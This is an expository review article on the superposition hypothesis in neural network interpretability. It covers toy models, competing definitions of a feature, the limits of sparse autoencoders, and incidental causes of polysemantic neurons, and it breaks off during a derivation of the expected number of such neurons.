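# The disputed foundations of the superposition hypothesis: what a feature is and why neurons become polysemantic

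## The superposition hypothesis and the case for it

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer of an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property has its own pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, use the hypothesis mainly to explain why many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things.

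### Neurons, directions and bases

A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. A layer of 1,000 neurons outputs 1,000 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the layer's 1,000-dimensional activation space. Provisionally, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a dog's snout. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons block the obvious way to interpret a network, which is to label its neurons one at a time and follow the connections between them.

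Most of the argument assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. The hypothesis has a weak form, which covers many features, and a strong form, which covers all of them. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that started most of this debate, also gives a reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so it can pick out a feature that has its own direction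 in a single step. A feature represented in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract.

Whether it makes sense to ask what one neuron means depends on the layer. If we multiply every vector in a word embedding space by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now represents something else. The individual coordinates therefore have no particular meaning. Most layers of neurons, by contrast, apply an activation function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to each coordinate separately. This makes the coordinate axes special, which is called having a privileged basis, and there is some pressure during training to align features with neurons.

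### Why a layer might share its dimensions

Even so, features often fail to line up with neurons. On the capacity account, this happens because the network has more useful features than dimensions, so it can't give each one its own neuron. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces this idea from studies of word embeddings in 2016 and 2018 to the general hypothesis that Chris Olah and colleagues developed from them in 2020.

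A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and near-perpendicularity may be good enough. The drawback is interference, a change in one feature's readout caused by other active features whose directions overlap with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees. If only feature 1 is active, the readout for each of its two neighbours is 0.31, although both are absent. Subtracting a small constant and then applying a ReLU removes these false readings but also slightly shrinks the true ones.

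Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. This is plausible for text, since most sentences mention neither Martin Luther King nor the rules of chess. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many features sparsity lets a layer store. Suppose a layer must carry m candidate features, at most k of them active at once, and a fixed linear readout must recover every value to within a small error ε. If each pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, the k active features together can't disturb any reading by more than ε. Random directions meet that requirement once the number of neurons is of the order of k² log m. So for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

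Garg and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can't do much better, because the width it requires grows almost as fast as the square of k. A nonlinear readout needs only about k log(m/k) neurons. So the capacity account faces no mathematical obstacle. Whether training finds such arrangements is an empirical question, which the toy model addresses.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Each input is a synthetic list x of n numbers, and each number represents one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to compress it into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx. It then computes a reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Each column of W is the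 direction of one feature in the compressed space. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stores depends on the sparsity S. When the features are always active, it stores the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stores four in two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stores all five as a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions or 80 in 20, also shift from dropping features to sharing dimensions as sparsity increases. A control network without the ReLU stores only the m most important features at every level of sparsity.

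The loss function shows why. For the network without the ReLU it comes down to two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second is the interference, and in a linear network the interference from an extra feature always adds at least as much loss as representing that feature removes. With a ReLU, when only feature i is active, at full strength, the interference with feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)², which is zero whenever the overlap is negative, or small enough for a negative bias to cancel. Errors then come mostly from inputs on which several features are active together, and sparsity makes those inputs rare.

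Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features and one dimension to represent them in, then varied the second feature's relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and how often both features were active. The network ignored the second feature, represented both features in the same dimension, or gave the second feature the whole dimension, and it switched abruptly between these arrangements as the conditions changed. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled at particular fractions of a dimension each: 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, and 2/5 for pentagons. A variant of the model also computed with shared neurons, producing the absolute values of more inputs than a separate circuit for each would allow.

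In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call this fraction of a dimension a feature's capacity. They showed that in a network with quadratic activations, sharing dimensions helps only when feature values have heavier tails than a bell curve, with a kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) above 3. Sparse features are well above this threshold. For example, an on/off feature that is active 5 percent of the time has a kurtosis of about 18.

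The toy model shows convincingly that superposition can occur in a neural network. Elhage and colleagues stress that it is the "ground truth" of this network, not just a convenient way to describe it afterwards. They can say this because they defined the features in advance, one per input coordinate and independent of each other in the basic runs, and used a loss function that rewards the network for recovering each one. Language models are trained without such a predefined list, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

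### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case fits on paper. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, take two independent on/off features, each active with probability p, and a single dimension to hold them. Store the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. To read them back, use ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. With p = 0.05 there are four possible inputs:

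| Active features | Probability | Stored number h | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | neither | 0 |
| first only | 0.0475 | 1 | first only | 0 |
| second only | 0.0475 | −1 | second only | 0 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | neither | 2 |

The scheme fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², and then it gets both wrong, so the expected total error is 2p² = 0.005. Storing the first feature perfectly and always reporting the second as absent gives an expected error of p = 0.05, ten times as much. Reporting the second feature's average instead of zero lowers that error only to 0.0475. Sharing has a lower expected error than always reporting the second feature as absent whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features get rarer.

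How well a feature can be recovered depends on the readout as well as the storage. A common score is R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout accounts for. The ReLU readout reaches R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as p shrinks. No linear readout exceeds 0.5, however sparse the features. At p = 0.05, the best linear estimate of the first feature is 0.55 when h is 1, 0.05 when h is 0, and −0.45 when h is −1. A straight line that rises for the first feature has to fall for the second, and it can't flatten out at zero. Interpretability researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear classifier, called a probe, to the activations. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the feature is missing.

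### A definition in two clauses

"More features than dimensions" is the usual short definition of superposition, and the example shows what it leaves vague. It doesn't say what it takes for a feature to count as represented. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, propose a stricter one. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

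1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with (is not perpendicular to) the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: some decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε.

Prieto and colleagues call a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder is enough to recover the feature, and non-linear otherwise. With a tolerance of 0.1, the two features in one dimension are in non-linear superposition at p = 0.05.

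Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and all three are often active together at equal strength. There are more features than dimensions, so one might call this superposition under the short definition. But the three directions sum to zero, so "all present" and "all absent" produce the same activation and no decoder can tell them apart. The recoverability clause therefore rules this case out. Conversely, two features with slightly slanted directions in a layer of a thousand neurons can satisfy both clauses of the stricter definition, although the layer has plenty of room for them. The stricter definition requires overlap and readability, but not a shortage of dimensions. To support the capacity account, one must also show that the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions.

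Neither definition mentions neurons, and neither should, because neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. This happens, for example, when two features have perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons.

### Evidence from trained language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence from real models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained probes limited to at most k neurons, for various small values of k, to detect more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that fire on many unrelated word sequences. The clearest examples involved compound words such as "social security". No neuron responded only to the phrase, but a few polysemantic neurons together could detect it. They estimated from this and from weight statistics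 that the first quarter of the fully connected layers uses much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single feature, such as whether the text is Python code.

The capacity account predicts this pattern. There are far more word pairs worth recognizing than neurons in a layer, each pair is rare, and the more common contextual features get neurons of their own. The evidence is still indirect. Gurnee and colleagues chose which features to probe for, restricted them to properties that most humans would recognize, and assumed from the start that polysemantic neurons result from superposition. They did not count the recoverable features in a layer and show that they outnumber its neurons.

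A newer and more quantitative argument starts from scaling laws, the regular decline in a language model's error as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) modified the toy model so that an optimizer setting controlled the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the error depended on how many features the network had dropped, so how quickly it fell depended on the features' frequencies. With strong superposition, the error fell in inverse proportion to the width m for a wide range of frequency distributions. This is because when many vectors are spread out over m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m.

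They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the error as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied α = 0.88 ± 0.06.

The match is striking for so simple a model, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Liu and colleagues treated tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, as the features, and measured overlaps only in the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into token predictions. That matrix has one row for each of more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand columns, so some overlap is certain unless most rows vanish. The measurement shows that the rows don't vanish, but it doesn't cover the abstract features of the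 intermediate layers, where the puzzle of polysemantic neurons arises. Superposition is also not the only possible explanation for an exponent near 1. In an earlier model, the same inverse law comes from averaging over many noisy, redundant parameters, although Liu and colleagues think that model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. They also acknowledge that they can't separate the error due to representation from the error due to the processing in between. *Emergent phases of superposition* has since generalized the theory, but this strengthens the toy model more than its link to real models.

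### Sparse autoencoders and what they assume

If the hypothesis is right, it makes sense to study a trained network's feature directions rather than its individual neurons. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder has many learned units, called latents, each of which computes a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector and applies a ReLU. Its decoder then reconstructs the activation vector by adding up one learned direction per latent, scaled by the latent's value. Training penalizes both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the latents' values. The second penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input.

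In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many latents had a recognizable meaning. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Changing a latent's value could change the model's output in the way the latent's label suggested.

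This is encouraging for the superposition hypothesis because a sparse sum of directions captures a good part of what a large model's layer contains. But the researchers chose 34 million as the size of their largest dictionary, so it isn't a count of the model's features. About 65 percent of the latents in that dictionary were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues say explicitly that they build on the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, so their results can't test either independently. Shi and colleagues list the method's further assumptions: each feature has a single direction, lives in one layer, and is sparse enough to separate from the others, and the activations contain enough information to determine the directions. The last assumption matters because two quite different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations about equally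 well, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show which of them, if either, matches the features the network uses.

The capacity account therefore has a working mechanism, which is mathematically possible on a vast scale, and suggestive evidence from real models. Three disputes remain about its foundations. The first is over what a feature is. Any count of features depends on the answer, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. The second is over what makes neurons polysemantic. Chance at initialization and the dynamics of training can also do so, even in networks with room for every feature, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The third is over how feature directions are arranged. In language models, the arrangement includes clusters of related features and circles,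 such as one for the months of the year, whereas an account built on independent features would lead us to expect directions spread as far apart as possible.

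## What counts as a feature

The capacity account compares the number of features with the number of dimensions in a layer. The architecture fixes the number of dimensions, since a layer with 4,000 neurons has 4,000 dimensions, but there is no agreed way to count features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) puts the interpretable features found in Claude 3 Sonnet at about twelve million and the features that large models use at hundreds of millions or more, but says the actual number "remains poorly understood". Twelve million is roughly the number of latents that were ever active in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, so the figure counts the active latents of one SAE.

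### Three working definitions

The broadest definition Elhage and colleagues considered was that a feature is any function of the input. This would make the superposition hypothesis trivially true. If a layer represents "cat" on one neuron and "car" on another, we can also read cat + car, cat − car and every other weighted mixture from the layer. These are all functions of the input, so two dimensions would hold infinitely many features. Elhage and colleagues made the related objection that cat and car seem to be features in some important sense, while cat + car seems to be only a mixture, and that the same features tend to form in different models.

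We could instead require that humans understand the property. That excludes most mixtures, but what counts as a feature would then depend on what people know. Elhage and colleagues give AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, as a counterexample. If it learned to detect a chemical structure that helps with the prediction, we might not understand the structure at first, but it would be odd to say that the network lacked the feature until we did.

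The working definition in "Toy Models of Superposition" is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear reliably in sufficiently sophisticated vision models. A property that we now see only in polysemantic neurons qualifies if a larger model would give it a neuron of its own. This definition allows for features that nobody understands and presumably rules out arbitrary combinations such as cat + car. It also fits the paper's picture of superposition, in which a small network noisily simulates a larger, sparser one whose neurons are the features.

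"Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, and calls this definition "slightly circular". A network is presumably large enough when every feature has a neuron, and we can't check that without already knowing the features. The definition also assumes part of the capacity account, namely that neurons stop being polysemantic once there are enough of them. If chance or training dynamics can make neurons polysemantic even in a network with spare capacity, a huge network might not dedicate a neuron to a genuine feature. The list of features may also never be complete, since a still larger network might add a neuron for tabby cats and then one for tabby cats on sofas.

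Elhage and colleagues weren't very attached to the definition and thought it important not to commit to one prematurely. They cite a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often research has to rethink its definitions. This caution causes no problems in the toy model, because they supplied the features themselves. In a language model, it leaves many questions open, even whether a representation is linear, which they note depends on what we consider the features to be.

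### Does every feature have a direction, and every direction a meaning?

Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the most sustained criticism of these assumptions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He doubts the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all or nearly all features have directions, though he thinks the weak form is well supported and does not dispute superposition. He also doubts the often unstated assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network, a view Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. He finds this view in the "sufficiently large network" definition, which makes sense only if there is a definite set of properties and a large enough network would give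 each one its own direction.

The assumption about meaning could be false even if every feature had a direction. For example, a network might run a procedure that repeats a step several times, and store the number of repetitions along a direction. This counter corresponds to nothing in the input or the output and makes sense only as part of the procedure, so a researcher who collected the texts that activate it most strongly might see no pattern in them. Smith found a milder case in small Pythia models. Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in the circuit he was studying, but looked more specific when he examined their strongest activations across the whole dataset. Ordinary concepts are also hard to count. It isn't obvious whether "dog" is one feature or a compound of breeds, or whether "dog" and "greyhound" should both count as features.

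Smith uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation to argue against the strong linear hypothesis. A chess player might look up how a knight moves in some inner rulebook, but applying that rulebook can't always require consulting another one. At some point the player is simply disposed to move knights correctly. In the same way, a network could have circuits and heuristics that produce legal knight moves without having any direction that represents the rule.

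One reason to believe that SAEs have missed most of a model's features is that the model can output many facts for which no one has found a latent. As Smith points out, this inference is valid only if a network must represent each fact with its own direction.

Smith's arguments are about what is possible. He doesn't identify a tacitly represented fact in a language model or estimate how common such facts are. He also says it isn't clear how many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis if someone spelled it out. Still, anyone who infers many features from a large amount of knowledge relies on that hypothesis.

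### Six features or nine

Smith illustrates the counting problem with a network that represents three shapes (circle, triangle and square) in three colours (red, blue and green). Suppose each of these six features has its own direction of length 1, all six directions are perpendicular, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. An SAE with six latents could learn exactly these features. An SAE with more latents could instead learn one for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape.

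The usual training objective favours a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, over a dictionary with six, one for each colour and each shape. Both reconstruct a blue square perfectly, but the objective also penalises the total size of the latents' values. In the smaller dictionary, the "blue" and "square" latents are each active at a value of 1, so the penalty is 2. In the larger one, only the "blue square" latent is active. Its direction is the diagonal between "blue" and "square", and its value is the length of that diagonal, √2 or about 1.41. The larger dictionary therefore has the lower loss, although it contains no information that the smaller one lacks. If the objects also came in three sizes, there would be nine separate features and 27 combinations, and the penalties would be 3 and about 1.73 respectively.

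The choice of features also determines whether the layer is in superposition. Suppose the layer has six dimensions and every input shows one object. If we count colours and shapes, there are six features and no two directions overlap. If we count combinations, there are nine features, and "blue square" overlaps with the four others that share its colour or shape. We can still recover all nine exactly by adding the colour reading to the shape reading, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU, which gives 1 for the combination that is present and 0 for the other eight. The combinations therefore satisfy both clauses of the definition by Prieto and colleagues and outnumber the dimensions, although the network is the same in both descriptions.

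*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a toy experiment in which SAEs learned combinations of features. The data had two features of one kind and two of another, and every input contained one of each kind. A small network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues studied stored the four features along the arms of a cross. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the diagonals between the arms. Critics replied that this was not a failure, at least when the two active features always had equal strength, because all the activations then lay on the diagonals and nothing in the SAE's training data distinguished the arms. That reply is less persuasive for a later version of the experiment, in which three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, so their activations lay on the arms. More of the SAEs learned the original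 features in that version, but not reliably.

### Data, network and dictionary

This disagreement arises because people use "feature" for three different things: a regularity in the data, a variable the network computes with, and a latent learned by an SAE. In the toy model, the first two coincide by construction. SAEs can recover superposed features in such models, which is much of the reason people trust them elsewhere. In a language model, which has a different training objective, the three may not coincide.

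*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* gives two hypothetical examples of SAE latents that don't match the model's own features. In the first, a model's training text leaves out Wikipedia, but an SAE is trained on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, although the model never saw that syntax in training and has not reserved a direction for it. In the second, an SAE trained on a model playing the games Civilization and Risk has a latent that looks like "strategic deception", but the model uses a broader variable for power dynamics. A monitor that relied on the latent would miss deception in other settings. The post proposes testing whether anyone can distinguish five SAE directions from five made-up directions with similar properties, using only the model and not the dataset.

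One response is to stop looking for a final definition. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, an essay by a former interpretability researcher, points out how hard it is to establish which variables a network itself uses. The only clear cases its author knows of are toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, and researchers can misread even those. For one small network trained on modular addition, researchers first described a layer as multiplying sines and cosines, then suspected that it approximated squares, and finally found that it approximated a trigonometric integral.

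The essay recommends choosing the unit to suit the purpose. Its example is a network that sorts pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes. We can describe a layer of this network with two features (redness and cubeness), with four (one for each type of object), or with one per training picture. Even if the network computes with two features, the description with four is useful because, if the network treats all objects of the same type alike, we can test its behaviour on four cases instead of on every possible picture. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* takes a similarly practical view, describing the number of learned features as a "knob" for the resolution at which we see the model.

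This is a good argument for using the word loosely in debugging. But the essay warns that an account built on variables other than the network's own will probably generalize differently from the network. The loose usage also does little to support the capacity account, because if we choose the number of features ourselves, we can't discover that it exceeds the number of dimensions.

A defender could reply that the exact number doesn't matter if features outnumber dimensions at every reasonable setting, since a language model with a few thousand dimensions per layer distinguishes far more people, places and words than that. This reply works only if the people, places and words have directions of their own and are not combinations of a smaller set of features, which is the question the coloured shapes raised. A smaller set could be enough, because twenty perpendicular on/off features can distinguish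 more than a million objects.

### Do SAEs find a unique set of units?

SAEs of different sizes don't converge on the same latents. If they did, that would be some reason to think that the latents were the network's features. In a larger SAE, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. Either the network has many specific features with similar directions, which a small SAE lumps together, or it has a few general features, which a large SAE combines into narrower latents.

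Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which would have to be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Adding latents that had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE mostly reduced its reconstruction error, by almost 10 percent in total when they moved latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one. For instance, the smaller SAE had nothing like the larger one's latent for the phrase "make sure". The small dictionaries were therefore missing information as well as being coarse.

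Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent out of five in 73 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE.

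However, the parts explain only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the list leaves out much of what makes up the Einstein direction. The meta-SAE is also biased towards sparse descriptions, just like the SAE it decomposes. Its latents are simpler, but we have no independent reason to call them atomic.

The evidence on whether SAEs find a unique list of features seems mixed. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94 percent of latents had a close match, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7 (an angle of less than about 46 degrees). But Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of latents were shared when they changed only the random starting weights of an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Differences in the models and in what counts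 as a match may explain part of the gap. Size probably matters too, since a related post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reports that overlap falls as SAEs get wider. The post also reports that many of the unshared latents are interpretable, so a clear meaning is poor evidence that a latent belongs to a unique list.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) looked for splitting in a task where they knew what to expect. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model uses the order of the two names, which is a simple either/or property. Their SAEs often split this property into ten or more latents, each of which was active on a small subset of sentences and had no clear meaning.

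They then reproduced the effect in a toy setting, drawing points in 100 dimensions from two round clouds centred at +μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. An SAE with 1,000 latents that they constructed at random had a lower total loss than the best SAE with one latent for each cloud, although the two-latent design might seem ideal. This held for every strength of the sparsity penalty, even in the limit of infinite data. The SAEs they trained with many latents also used many of them.

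Using 1,000 latents for two features is less paradoxical than it sounds. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 100 comes from the random spread within the clouds. Two latents along the line between the centres can account for at most 5 of the 104, so the objective rewards extra latents that capture some of the rest. Whether those latents are superfluous depends on whether we regard the spread as noise, and the SAE's objective doesn't include that judgment. Makelov and colleagues likewise say that splitting the name-order property doesn't necessarily mean that the language model's SAE failed, because the property may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's activations.

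Other problems come more clearly from the SAEs themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features of a synthetic dataset. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an SAE mixes correlated features together if it has too few or too many active latents per input, and concludes that most SAEs in use have too few. *A Is for Absorption* describes latents that seem to detect words starting with a particular letter but fail to fire on some of those words.

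Together, these results are strong evidence that we can't count a network's features by counting latents. They are much weaker evidence that the network has no definite set of features, because SAEs could be splitting, merging and missing the features in such a set. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they tested only two models and no very large SAEs. A successful SAE also doesn't show that features outnumber dimensions, since dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

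### From decodable to used

It helps to ask what a given piece of evidence shows about a feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims:

| Level | What researchers must show |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature to within a chosen tolerance |
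| L3, identification | The feature's direction can be worked out from the activations, up to sign and scale |
| L4, substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations |
| L5, causal use | Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the results of changes to which nobody fitted it |

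Success at one level need not carry over to another, as the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained show. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from 24,576 latents avoided 97.5 percent of the damage that zeroing the layer does to GPT-2's predictions. Using 98,304 latents avoided 98.0 percent. The two dictionaries are nearly indistinguishable at L4, although one has four times as many units.

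Different definitions of a feature require different levels. If any function of the input counts, L1 is enough. A human-interpretable property also needs only L1 or L2, which a probe can establish. According to the essay on generic "features", researchers in practice usually mean a property whose representation they can manipulate to change the model's behaviour in a sensible way, which requires L5. The "sufficiently large network" definition requires at least L3, because a dedicated neuron picks out one particular direction. It also requires a comparison with a larger network, which none of the six levels covers. If features are the variables the network computes with, including loop counters that mean nothing on their own, the claim needs L5 and preferably L6.

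The recoverability clause in the definition of superposition is a claim at L2, where the three colours and three shapes work as well as features as their nine combinations do. To choose between them, we could train the network without showing it a green triangle. If its later layers read colour and shape separately, they should handle the first green triangle correctly, but if they rely on a separate detector for each combination, they should fail because they have none for this one.

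## Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, and some neurons only look polysemantic. So even if researchers agreed on a list of features, finding polysemantic neurons would not show that a network had too few dimensions for them.

### Rotated and mixed features

In a layer with two neurons and two features, each neuron responds to one feature if the features' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, though the first neuron's activation rises for one and falls for the other. The directions are still perpendicular, and undoing the rotation recovers both features' values exactly, so the network hasn't compressed anything. As Shi and colleagues point out, polysemanticity in this case is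 a property of the coordinate system.

We should expect this kind of polysemanticity in layers without a privileged basis, because nothing encourages features to align with individual neurons. It is harder to produce in a layer of ReLU neurons. ReLU outputs are never negative, and two directions without negative coordinates can be perpendicular only if they share no neurons. Rotated features could stay perpendicular only if they moved the activations up and down around a positive baseline.

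Neurons may also mix features because the computation uses combinations of them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post from 2024, gives the example of a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and approximate each square with straight-line pieces, so its neurons respond to x + y or x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would call these neurons polysemantic, even though the network has more neurons than the problem has dimensions. One could also say that x + y and x − y are the real features, which would make the neurons monosemantic.

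The post also suggests that two strongly correlated properties may share a neuron. Its author doubts that correlation or useful mixing explains the clearest cases in language models, where a neuron responds to things that seem completely unrelated. The author thinks a more likely alternative to superposition is that training settles on a low-loss solution that isn't the best one available.

### Collisions during training

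In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) describe a cause they call incidental polysemanticity. Random initial weights can tie two unrelated features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the tie even if other neurons are free.

A preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in a variant of the toy model by Elhage and colleagues. The network has n features and at least as many neurons, m. It reconstructs its input x as ReLU(WWᵀx), without biases, and row Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Training minimizes

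Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The last term is an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' activations multiplied by a constant λ. Leaving out some constant factors, gradient descent changes Wᵢ at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

Lecomte and colleagues treat the three terms as forces. Feature benefit lengthens a direction until it reaches length 1. Interference pushes apart any two directions less than 90 degrees apart. Regularization moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same rate, regardless of the weight's size.

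Feature benefit and regularization together concentrate each feature on one neuron. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.4 on two neurons, and regularization lowers both at a rate of λ = 0.1. The squared length of the feature's direction is 0.8, so feature benefit raises each weight at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 times its size, which gives 0.16 and 0.08. The larger weight therefore grows while the smaller one shrinks. In general, a weight grows only if it exceeds λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²). This threshold rises as the feature becomes more concentrated, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

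Interference is weak early in training because random directions are nearly perpendicular. It starts to matter when two features, say dogs and airplanes, concentrate on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the directions have a positive dot product, and interference shrinks both weights until at least one reaches zero. If the weights have opposite signs, the dot product is negative and the ReLU replaces it with zero, so nothing in the loss separates the two features. Training then ends with a neuron that outputs 1 for dogs and −1 for airplanes. This is the scheme described earlier for storing two features in one dimension, but here the network had enough dimensions to store them separately.

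We can now estimate how many such neurons to expect. Two given features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half the time those weights have opposite signs. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/4m

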